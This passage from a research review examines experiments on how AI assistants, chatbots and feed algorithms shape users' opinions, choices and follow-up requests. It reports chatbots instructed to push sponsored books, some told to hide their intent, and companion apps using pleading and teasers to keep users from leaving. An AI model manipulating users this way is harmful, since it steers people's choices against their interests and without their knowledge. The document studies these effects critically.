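| Questions | +0.07 | 0.379 | 2.96 |
| Suggestions | −0.03 | 0.333 | 2.78 |
| Rewriting by the model | −0.09 | 0.309 | 3.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot | not measured | 0.378 | 2.70 |
| No AI | not measured | 0.343 | 2.68 |

Rewriting produced the best ideas and also the most similar ones. Maier and colleagues closely read 20 conversations from each group, and in the rewriting group 90% of people had simply accepted the model's version. Each of them probably gained a better idea, but comparing people showed that the model had drawn them towards the same part of the range of ideas. This is a problem for neutrality of aim even if nobody has a complaint.

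The experiment comparing suggestions with questions changed both what participants knew and how much effort they made, so its results don't show how much each contributed. One participant first proposed using car cameras for video calls, then moved on to personal security after the model pointed out that the cameras could work in low light and detect infrared. This information was true, so the new idea came at least partly from learning it and not from the form of the question. The question group also found the work more demanding than the rewriting group did, with ratings of 60 and 41 on a 100-point scale.

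A second experiment makes a general rule about suggestions even less likely. Maier and colleagues asked 640 people for an idea for a product that would appeal to students and cost less than £40. This time, people who got suggestions produced much more diverse ideas than people whose ideas the model rewrote in one go, by about one standard deviation. People who got questions produced less diverse ideas than those with the ordinary chatbot, by about half a standard deviation. The researchers propose that inventing a product makes people start from a real need, so they treat suggestions as inspiration rather than as a finished answer. In both experiments, questions left more diversity than a single rewrite by the model.

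Similar wording can also make people's ideas look more alike than they are. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) compared people's answers to writing tasks with the AI suggestions they had seen. The suggestions made people's answers more like them in vocabulary, structure and sentiment, most strongly when the AI offered a complete answer rather than an outline. The answers also tended to become closer to the suggestions in meaning, but that increase could have been due to chance.

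### Writing while an assistant suggests the next sentence

In a tool that completes sentences, the draft serves as the request, because the model continues the text already written. If a suggestion changes the draft, it also changes what the model receives next.

The best-known experiment on this is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3, a model now several generations old. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is either good or bad.

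People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect.

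The ease of accepting suggestions explains part of the effect on the posts. People who finished in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, while those who took four to six minutes moved by 0.20. But people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the survey offered no suggestions, so ease can't explain all of the results. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion, and 30% of those who didn't, said that its suggestions were unbalanced.

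Jakesch and colleagues wanted to find out how strongly such a tool could influence writers. When a writer argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions tended to shift to that side too, so the researchers inserted a further hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the suggestions on the intended side. An assistant without that instruction would presumably influence people with firm views less.

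In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how the influence works. They had 19 people write with a similar assistant, then played back a recording of each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. Many described being interrupted when they paused to find a thought. A suggestion would appear, and they would start judging it instead. One said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading."

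Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. The suggestion first draws the writer's attention. The writer then asks whether they agree with it, which is a much easier test to pass than whether they would have said it themselves. Finally, they reword it or add an example from their life. One man had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". He may have learned or remembered something true each time and still have come away with a one-sided picture, because the assistant's suggestions determined which truths he considered. This outcome falls somewhere between gaining knowledge and acquiring a false belief.

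To see how common this was, Bhat and colleagues reanalysed 1,291 of the 2023 writing sessions, sorting the text and suggestions into 20 topics. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person wrote about it by 3.97, or by 1.65 when only words people typed themselves were counted. If a topic had a 20% chance of appearing without a suggestion, these increases would raise it to about 50% and 29% respectively.

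Those figures can't show that the suggestions caused the difference, because someone who has begun a sentence about loneliness will tend to get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not strictly causal. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone did, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections.

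The assistant also changed the kind of effort people made more than the amount. It supplied about 31% of the average post but saved only about 7.5% of the writing time. Bhat and colleagues estimate that people spent at least 37 seconds of a roughly four-minute session judging suggestions. A record of accepted suggestions would miss some of the assistant's influence. One writer disliked its cheerful tone so much that they began arguing against its points, and so wrote about topics it had chosen.

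### When people already have an opinion

Influence can be much weaker when someone has a stated view and the assistant openly disagrees. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, gave each of 266 people one of 50 contested topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS. A third read a fixed statement against their own view and could search the web. The rest argued for at least ten minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot told to take the opposite side. For half of these people, the chatbot also had information about their background and opinions.

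On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points after the statement and 0.87 after the ordinary chatbot. After adjusting for topic, opinions changed by 0.12 points more with the ordinary chatbot than with the statement, which could easily be chance, and by 0.18 points more with the personalised chatbot, which could also be chance. The position the chatbot expressed moved by 1.2 points in the ordinary version and nearly 1.5 in the personalised one, mostly towards the person's own.

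This is a useful check on the co-writing results, but it doesn't show that chatbots have no effect on opinions. The comparison group had also read a case against their view, so the experiment shows only that a conversation added little to a written argument. The measure records the size of a change but not its direction, so it treats someone who moved away from the chatbot's position the same as someone who moved toward it. The margin of error is also wide enough (about −0.2 to +0.5 points for the ordinary chatbot) to allow for a modest effect.

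Timing may explain some of the contrast with co-writing. Jiang and colleagues had people write down their opinion before the chatbot replied, while Jakesch and colleagues' assistant made suggestions while people were still working out what to say. People making requests to an assistant may also have already decided what they want, or may still be deciding. One person knows they want a blind for the study window, while another types "ideas for my study?" and waits to see what comes back. But the two experiments used different models, topics and measures, so the timing explanation remains a guess.

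Neither experiment isolates a change in preferences. An opinion about GPS tracking depends on both what a person believes the tracking does and how much they value privacy, and a single rating can't separate the two.

The chatbot's movement can also affect later requests. If an assistant drifts towards what a user has said, the user's early messages shape its later answers, and the user then bases the next request on those answers. The user meets less and less resistance to a view they already had. Participants noticed the gap narrowing but underestimated how much it had narrowed.

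### The chat format and earlier answers

An assistant can also affect requests through its format, before it has suggested anything. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, asked people to spend eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning, using either ChatGPT or Google Search without its AI summaries. In diaries of how they went about it, participants described starting with a narrow query in 32 of 98 ChatGPT entries, compared with 5 of 140 Google entries. One Google user searched for how much of each macronutrient a balanced meal needs, while a ChatGPT user gave their height, weight and activity level and asked how much a person should eat.

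The diaries suggest several reasons. Some people felt they were talking to a nutrition coach, so they told ChatGPT about themselves. Others reopened an old conversation instead of starting a new one. One person asked a broad question but got a personal guide because ChatGPT had kept their details from the day before. In another case, a participant asked about macronutrients, and ChatGPT responded with a meal plan and offered a grocery list. The participant accepted the offer and intended to keep using ChatGPT for meal plans after the study.

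However, people rarely mentioned such offers in their diaries as the source of a next step. They reported following a lead from the tool in only 4 ChatGPT entries and 7 Google entries. Some found ChatGPT's follow-up prompts a nuisance and ignored them. Company logs are better than diaries for measuring how often people click on suggested queries.

An earlier laboratory study, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), found a similar narrowing in conversational search compared with ordinary search. Mittal and colleagues summarise the result as a shift towards personal, opinionated and highly specific queries.

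Few people produced the large gap between 32 of 98 and 5 of 140. Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT finished the study, along with 21 of the 40 assigned to Google. Each ChatGPT user contributed seven of the entries that the researchers analysed, so as few as five people could have written all 32 with a narrow start. Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the counts as measurements. So many people dropped out that differences between those who remained in each group could also explain part of the gap, despite the random assignment.

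A narrow query isn't necessarily worse than a broad one. Google Search can't do much with someone's height and weight, so its users had little reason to type them. The ChatGPT users may have wanted the same knowledge and asked for it in the way the tool made easy. They may have lost some chance to come across other information, since Google users described casual browsing in 62 entries and ChatGPT users in only 9. The ChatGPT group also scored lower on a final knowledge test (11.6 against 12.9), but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

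Taking a format away can show whether it changed people's habits or only made some requests easier to write. *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025) describes a graduate robotics course in which some students wrote to ChatGPT through a structured interface while others used the ordinary chat box. Students with the structured interface wrote a higher share of clear "development" prompts, a type associated with larger learning gains. The interface also seems to have put some students off, since 46% of those using it wrote three prompts or fewer, compared with 25% of the others. In the next session everyone used the ordinary chat box, and the difference in the share of development prompts disappeared. This suggests that the interface had made these prompts easier to write without creating a lasting habit. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people's opinions in the same sitting as the writing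 task, so their study doesn't show whether the shift they found lasted even until the next day.

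## Experiments on whether people value what they were led to choose

Random assignment can show that an assistant changed what people chose, but if researchers measure only the choice, they can't tell whether the change was good for those people. If accepted suggestions counted as evidence of benefit, as the proxy claim holds, an assistant that steered people more strongly would produce more of this evidence. Testing the claim requires a second measure, such as what people would give up to keep what they chose, whether they enjoy it, or whether they object once they learn how they came to choose it.

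The second measure is easiest to find when one option is plainly worse. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered people two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, so nobody had a good reason to pick the worse one. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot had as much influence when it appeared to come from a bank with a disclosed interest in the choice. In the desk-lamp example, an offer could make requests either better or worse evidence of benefit, and both effects occurred in this experiment.

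Few everyday choices include an option that is worse for everyone. When someone chooses a novel or a conversation, for example, researchers need another way to tell whether the person benefited.

### Sponsored books and the one-dollar test

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, to receive after the study. Of the books each person saw, the software secretly designated a random fifth as sponsored. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and, across two experiments, assigned people to five versions of the shop.

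One version was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. In another, a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these three included a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another they also told the chatbot to hide its intent. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time, and the researchers found no significant differences between the models.

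| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any steering | Kept the book over $1 | Change in keeping after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
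| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect compared with random picks, which would be sponsored 20% of the time. Persuasion nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books compared with search. The warning and labels may have reduced that rate slightly, but the difference could be due to chance. Most people didn't notice the open persuasion, but those who did usually identified the right books.

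The chatbots praised sponsored books almost every time, but people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot also added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. The models picked their own tactics in each conversation, so this is only a correlation. It fits what can happen with menus, where people pass over an option because the assistant barely mentions it.

After choosing, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Those the chatbot had tried to persuade didn't take the dollar noticeably more often than others, though many should have if it had merely worn them down. The share who kept their book was 4.6 percentage points higher after open persuasion than after search, with a margin of error from 4.7 points lower to 13.8 points higher. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced genuine conviction.

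That is a fair reading, and the result rules out a large overall drop in how many people thought their book was worth a dollar. But it doesn't show that the steered people were as well off as they would have been otherwise, because open persuasion changed the choices of roughly 39 people in every 100 and the test averages over all 100. If persuasion made no difference to the other 61, the share of those 39 who kept their book could have fallen by about 12 points and the overall result would still be within the margin of error.

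The test also detects a loss only when a book's value falls below a dollar. Someone who was talked into a book worth $2 to them, but would otherwise have found one worth $6, still keeps it, so the test misses the loss. There is some reason to expect such losses, because the sponsored book was picked at random from the five, whereas a person choosing freely takes the one that appeals most.

The test's timing is also a problem, because people took it just after hearing the pitch and before reading any of the book. Any false impression from the pitch therefore still counted in the book's favour, and the chatbots often made claims about a sponsored book's reception that they couldn't have checked. Even a stricter test would miss a change in taste. If the 25 people with induced redesigns were offered a full refund of £200, the five who had underestimated the cost would accept, but the ten who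 had acquired a taste for interiors would refuse, even though they had lost £120 each by their earlier tastes.

About two-thirds of participants took the dollar, even in the search version, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Choosing a free book shows which one a person prefers but, like accepting any easy offer, is weak evidence of how much they want it.

The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and let people choose again. Most of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book after open persuasion kept it again, but 26 took the dollar, and 5 people switched the other way. Some of those who switched were probably objecting to the steering rather than to the book, since the number of people keeping their book also fell in the chat version that only put sponsored books first.

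People rated the shopping experience higher with the persuasive chatbot than with search (4.16 against 3.85 out of 5), but they were no more confident that the book would suit them. A company that relied on ratings of the conversation would learn little about whether the book suited the customer.

People can also like advice without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. Those who got advice had stated a preference before the conversation, which may have made them harder to influence than someone browsing for a novel.

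### Paying more for an established brand

Shoppers may spend more with a chatbot even when nobody has told it to sell. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Participants used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. All three chatbot groups spent more than the search group, and the increase was largest with the customised ChatGPT, at over €1 on average.

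Zac and Gal explain that Amazon's search tends to favour best-sellers, while the chatbots directed people to established brands, which often cost more. The products people bought with a chatbot had no better user ratings. Chatbot users also did not seem to be paying more for convenience, since they found the task harder and reported less trust than the search group did.

Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini were not instructed to raise spending. Like obstetricians, they may simply have habits, such as naming familiar brands. These habits differ between products. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, found that ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79% of its answers and Gemini in 7%. The same request may therefore get a personal recommendation from one assistant and a list from another.

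User ratings are a rough measure of quality. Buyers know the price when they rate a product, so an €8 T-shirt and a €12 one can both get four stars without being equally good. The ratings also come from other people, who may not care about a brand that a particular buyer enjoys wearing. The experiment is good evidence that chatbots changed what people paid, but weaker evidence that buyers got nothing for the extra money.

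### Wanting more while liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that people can want more of something after weeks of using it without benefiting from it. Wanting more after weeks of use still seems better evidence of benefit than a choice made minutes after a sales pitch.

They studied relationship-seeking AI, which simulates emotion, talks about itself and shows signs of investing in a bond with the user. To vary this behaviour precisely, they trained a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations. Adding the vector made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. Unlike a written instruction, the vector kept working when a user asked the model to behave differently. They used five doses, from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving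 the model unchanged.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic (personal matters or British politics), and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions roughly a month later.

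In the first session, people rated the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than they had at first and the cold ones more so. They never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones. Their sense that the AI understood them declined over the month, and faster with the warm versions.

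Attachment, by contrast, increased over the month. When people rated each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, their sadness grew in every group, but faster in the warm ones. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.83 percentage points higher than people who had used a cold one, after adjusting for their answers at the start. The scale ran from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this". After a single session, the dose had no clear effect on this intention a month later.

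Liking, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at the moderately warm dose of 0.5 and fell somewhat at the strongest dose. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models and estimated that the median one released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at a dose of 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the dose with the largest effect.

A month with a warm version brought no measurable gain in wellbeing over a month with a cold one, based on standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so even a modest benefit is unlikely. People's mood improved a little more after a warm conversation than after a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month.

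Kirk and colleagues say that AI optimised for immediate appeal may create "self-reinforcing cycles of demand". These resemble Galbraith's loop, in which satisfying a want produces more of it. Their evidence covers one part of the loop, from using the AI to intending to seek more of it. They did not track whether people acted on that intention, or whether acting on it strengthened the want again.

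The measure of wanting is also indirect, because being sad that something is ending is not quite the same as wanting more of it. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the model. The figure of 5.83 also compares warm versions with deliberately cold ones, so part of it may come from the cold versions putting people off AI companionship. The effect could be smaller when compared with an ordinary assistant.

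For most participants, wanting and liking moved together. The researchers classified people by their individual trends and found that both rose in 45% and both fell in 18%. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. A wish for more was therefore still some evidence of benefit, but the AI's warm manner made it somewhat less reliable.

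### Staying after saying goodbye

A user who says goodbye to a chatbot is asking for the conversation to end. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond by having GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye 200 times on each. On five of the apps, the companion tried to keep the user from leaving in 374 of 1,000 farewells, for example by pleading or by hinting at something it had yet to reveal. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

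The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and got either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After the friendly farewell, people on average stayed for 16 seconds and sent another 0.23 messages. The most effective reply was a teaser: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who got it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, more than 14 times as many. The other four replies also kept people longer.

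Curiosity helped explain the teaser's effect, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after every kind of manipulative reply. Enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement. In a repeat with 1,160 people, the teaser raised curiosity by at least 15 points out of 100 and left expected enjoyment unchanged, but the researchers estimated that this curiosity added only 6 or 7 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, which an app that counted messages would record as engagement.

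Curiosity can be a good reason to stay. The researchers asked whether people had expected to enjoy continuing, not whether they had enjoyed it. People also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have minded staying. The results show that time spent with a companion is poor evidence of enjoyment, but they don't show that an extra minute did anyone much harm.

People's objections were not a reliable guide either. The researchers showed 1,137 other people a goodbye and one of the replies. Participants rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Both pleading and pretending to grab the user's arm made them much more inclined to stop using such an app, but the teaser did not. The tactic that kept people longest was among those they held least against the company.

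### Preferring a distorted version of one's own opinion

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared people's opinions with the text an AI assistant wrote to express them, in studies involving 2,939 writers. In the main study, 1,501 people in Britain rated their agreement with political statements, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each statement. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from one of these three inputs. The writers could edit the AI's paragraph, and then chose whether they would use it or their own to explain their opinion to someone.

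Writers preferred the AI's paragraph 63% of the time, and the reason they gave most often was that it reflected their opinion better. They edited it in only 23% of cases. Readers who didn't know who had written what then rated both versions on 100-point scales. Writers seemed clearer (by 9.5 points), more confident (by 7.8) and more politically extreme (by 4.5) when they used AI. Readers' impressions also matched what writers said about themselves less accurately than when the writers used their own words, so in this respect the AI expressed their opinions worse, even though they usually preferred its version.

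Writers welcomed looking clearer but did not want to look more extreme, rating their acceptance of that at only 35 out of 100. One explanation is that they hadn't noticed the change. Röttger and colleagues tested this with another 669 writers, warning some of them that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme. The warnings didn't reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it. But the warnings described a general tendency and didn't point to a sentence in the writer's paragraph that overstated their view, so some writers may have assumed that their own paragraph was fine.

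The other explanation is a trade-off, and a further experiment with 769 writers supports it. The researchers used the readers' ratings to train reward models, which predict how people will rate a text. One model estimated how extreme each of several AI paragraphs would look, and another did the same for the writer's own paragraph. The system then chose the AI paragraph whose estimate was closest to that of the writer's own. This cut the polarising distortion by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%. The less extreme paragraphs also made writers look less clear and less confident.

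A developer who trained the assistant on writers' choices would therefore have a reason to leave the distortion in. But that doesn't prove the writers were choosing badly, since someone can dislike the distortion and still sensibly prefer the paragraph overall. Some may also have got something they wanted, because other readers found AI-assisted paragraphs more persuasive than people's own, especially when the AI had changed the impression a lot. The distortion helped writers win people over but made the paragraphs worse at conveying what they thought, and the request didn't specify which mattered more.

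### What each yardstick assumes

These researchers could not test whether people benefited without some idea of what benefit is. Their measures assume different views of welfare.

| Yardstick | View of welfare it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid for similar quality, or choice of a plainly worse fund | Money helps people pursue whatever aims they have | Value that the quality measure leaves out, such as pleasure in a brand |
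| Keeping the thing instead of cash | People benefit by getting what they now want | Wants and beliefs that the sales pitch produced |
| Later wish for more | People benefit by getting what they go on wanting | Wanting that continues after liking has faded |
| Enjoyment | A good life is a pleasant one | Worthwhile things that aren't pleasant |
| Health and loneliness questionnaires | Some conditions are good for everyone | Benefits outside those conditions |
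| Objection when informed | People benefit by getting what they would endorse if they knew how they came to choose it | Influence that people don't mind, even if it costs them something |

Money comes closest to being a neutral aim, because people can spend it on whatever they care about. This makes the experiment with the two funds so persuasive, but also hard to copy for anything people don't buy for its financial return. A helper that aimed at enjoyment or health would give up that neutrality, because each reflects a more specific view of a good life.

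Judging help by what the person later wants means accepting wants that the helper produced, although this standard looks neutral because it accepts any want. It is the standard closest to request-based helpfulness, which would treat a user's return for more companionship as another request to fulfil.

Asking people whether they object once they have been informed relies on their own judgement, so it respects neutrality of aim. But someone still has to decide what to tell them and how. Salvi and colleagues told people exactly which books the chatbot had promoted, and some changed their minds. A general warning about AI writing had almost no effect.

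Different measures of whether an AI helped can also conflict for the same people. After a month with a warm AI, people wanted more AI companionship than those who had used a cold one, but were no healthier or less lonely. A developer and a critic could accept all of these results and still disagree about which version helped more, with the developer citing the desire for more companionship and the critic citing the questionnaires on health and loneliness.

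## Field experiments on recommender feeds and suggested queries

In a laboratory study, someone picks a book or a smart lock once and the experiment ends. People return to a social-media feed every day, and what they did yesterday affects what it shows them today. Researchers and companies can change the feed for a random share of users and compare them with the rest weeks later. People mostly make requests of a feed by clicking on a post, watching a video to the end or following an account, rather than in words, and these requests depend on what the feed has already shown them.

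### Two feeds on X

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. The chronological feed is much closer to request-based helpfulness, because it shows users only posts from accounts they asked for.

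For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 finished the study. Beforehand, 24% had used the chronological feed and 76% the algorithmic one, so the researchers could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between users who switched and users who stayed on their original feed.

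| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Share of top policy priorities that Republicans favour | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

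Every difference in the last column could easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the effects of switching the algorithm on, except perhaps the effect on following activists. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1% against 14.6%) and a much smaller share of posts from news outlets (11.3% against 26.7%).

The change in which accounts people followed is most directly relevant to request endogeneity, because following an account is a standing request to see its posts. Gauthier and colleagues worked out what users would have seen on a chronological feed at the end of the study. Conservative accounts would have supplied 9 percentage points more of the posts for people who had switched to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed, a 60% increase. If the people who switched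 went back to the chronological feed, it would show them posts from the accounts they followed, including those the algorithm had led them to follow.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive. Only 599 people in the whole study recorded their feeds at the end, and the 3.7-point rise in following conservative accounts amounts to about ten people.

They also conclude that the effects persist, but they infer this from the people whose algorithm they switched off. Those people kept following the same accounts, and their opinions showed no detectable change over seven weeks. They did not switch the algorithm on for one group, switch it off again and survey the same people later. The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it, and people who like to control their feed may react differently to losing that control. The contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching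 it off remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but this adjustment can't rule out differences in unrecorded traits.

The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported, on hostility between the parties or on wellbeing. It did change which problems people thought most important, which is close to a change in what they want from a government. But someone who sees more posts about crime may come to believe there is more of it. The survey didn't separate new priorities from new beliefs, so it doesn't show that people's preferences themselves changed.

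### Clicks and opinions can move separately

A company that tracks only clicks may miss a change in its users. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers reordered people's feeds on X without the platform's help. Their browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension pushed these posts far down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

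After a week, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second. These changes in mood had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants hadn't noticed that the extension affected their experience.

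Time on the site, reposts and likes did not change significantly, but engagement may still have changed. The repost rate was about twice as high among people who saw more hostile posts as in their control group (1.07% against 0.52%), although this could be chance. Piccardi and colleagues think any real effect on engagement is probably small. If so, a company could make its users noticeably more or less hostile to each other with almost no change in its usual figures.

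Experiments on YouTube recommendations found roughly the reverse. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looks like YouTube and slanted its recommendations towards more partisan videos. The slant changed what people watched but had no detectable short-term polarising effect on their attitudes. With four experiments and nearly 9,000 participants, Liu and colleagues had a good chance of detecting any large effect.

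But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The result is evidence against the idea that a few slanted videos quickly change people's politics. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a feed that people use for seven weeks while following more accounts.

A post's position can also change how many clicks it gets without changing people's opinion of it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on an imitation of Reddit's page of popular posts. Posts lower on the page got about 40% less engagement, but position did not affect how relevant, trustworthy or good people thought the posts were. People rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices. Clicks therefore partly reflect where a post was on the screen, and a company that trains a system on clicks has to allow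 for that.

### A reminder to go to bed

In one of the largest field experiments, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users tried to get people to use its app less. In 2022, it asked 28 celebrities to record videos kindly telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week, the platform raised the ranking of these reminders for a randomly chosen group of users. It stopped doing so for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others.

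The chosen group's late-night use rose by 14.75% that week, and their total use by 2.18%. Only 18% of them had received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. The reminder was one short video in a feed of about 400 a day. Luo and colleagues estimate that it nearly doubled late-night use among people who received it because of the experiment. Eight weeks after the campaign, the chosen group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

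The feed also changed over those eight weeks. Games took up a 3.9% larger share of the chosen group's recommendations than of the other group's, and books took up a 2.4% smaller share. The platform had briefly altered what people saw, and the recommender had apparently adjusted to the new data from their reactions. This is a real case of the auto-induced distribution shift seen in simulated recommenders.

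Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed existing demand that the recommender had missed. If the recommender underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows them any, and so gets little evidence to correct the estimate. In their view, the reminders supplied that evidence. Alternatively, the videos may have acted as advertisements and made people more interested in celebrities and similar entertainment.

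To compare these explanations, the researchers used a simple identity:

videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos watched.

The first factor depends on what the recommender offers, and the second on how people respond. Recommendations rose most for the kinds of video that celebrity fans had already tended to see. The share watched rose in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. An advertisement for celebrities should have made people especially keen on related videos, so Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the recommender got better at matching videos to people. They can't rule out that the reminders made people fonder of the platform in general. However, viewing of live streams, which the recommender didn't control, did not rise.

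This is good evidence against a celebrity advertisement as the explanation, but weaker evidence that the demand had been there all along. If a feed shows someone more games for eight weeks, they may acquire a taste for games and then watch more of what it recommends. The figures would be the same whether the feed had got better at guessing old tastes or people's tastes had changed to fit the feed. Some details also fit the discovery explanation poorly. The share of games grew much more than the share of celebrity videos (3.9% against 0.6%). The explanation also predicts that the feed should change most for people who had been getting a moderate number of celebrity videos, but the evidence for that pattern could be due to chance.

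Even when a demand existed beforehand, people may prefer not to satisfy it late at night. Luo and colleagues measured what people watched and how long they stayed, but leave open whether anyone was better off. A viewer who meant to go to bed at midnight could have got a feed that better matched their tastes and slept worse because of it.

### Training an assistant to write the next request

An assistant can write the user's next request in full, as well as respond to signs of interest. After answering a question, many assistants show a few follow-up questions as buttons. Tapping one sends it as if the user had typed it.

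*Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, trains a model to write follow-up questions. The model proposes a set of them based on the user's latest query, the assistant's answer and the earlier conversation.

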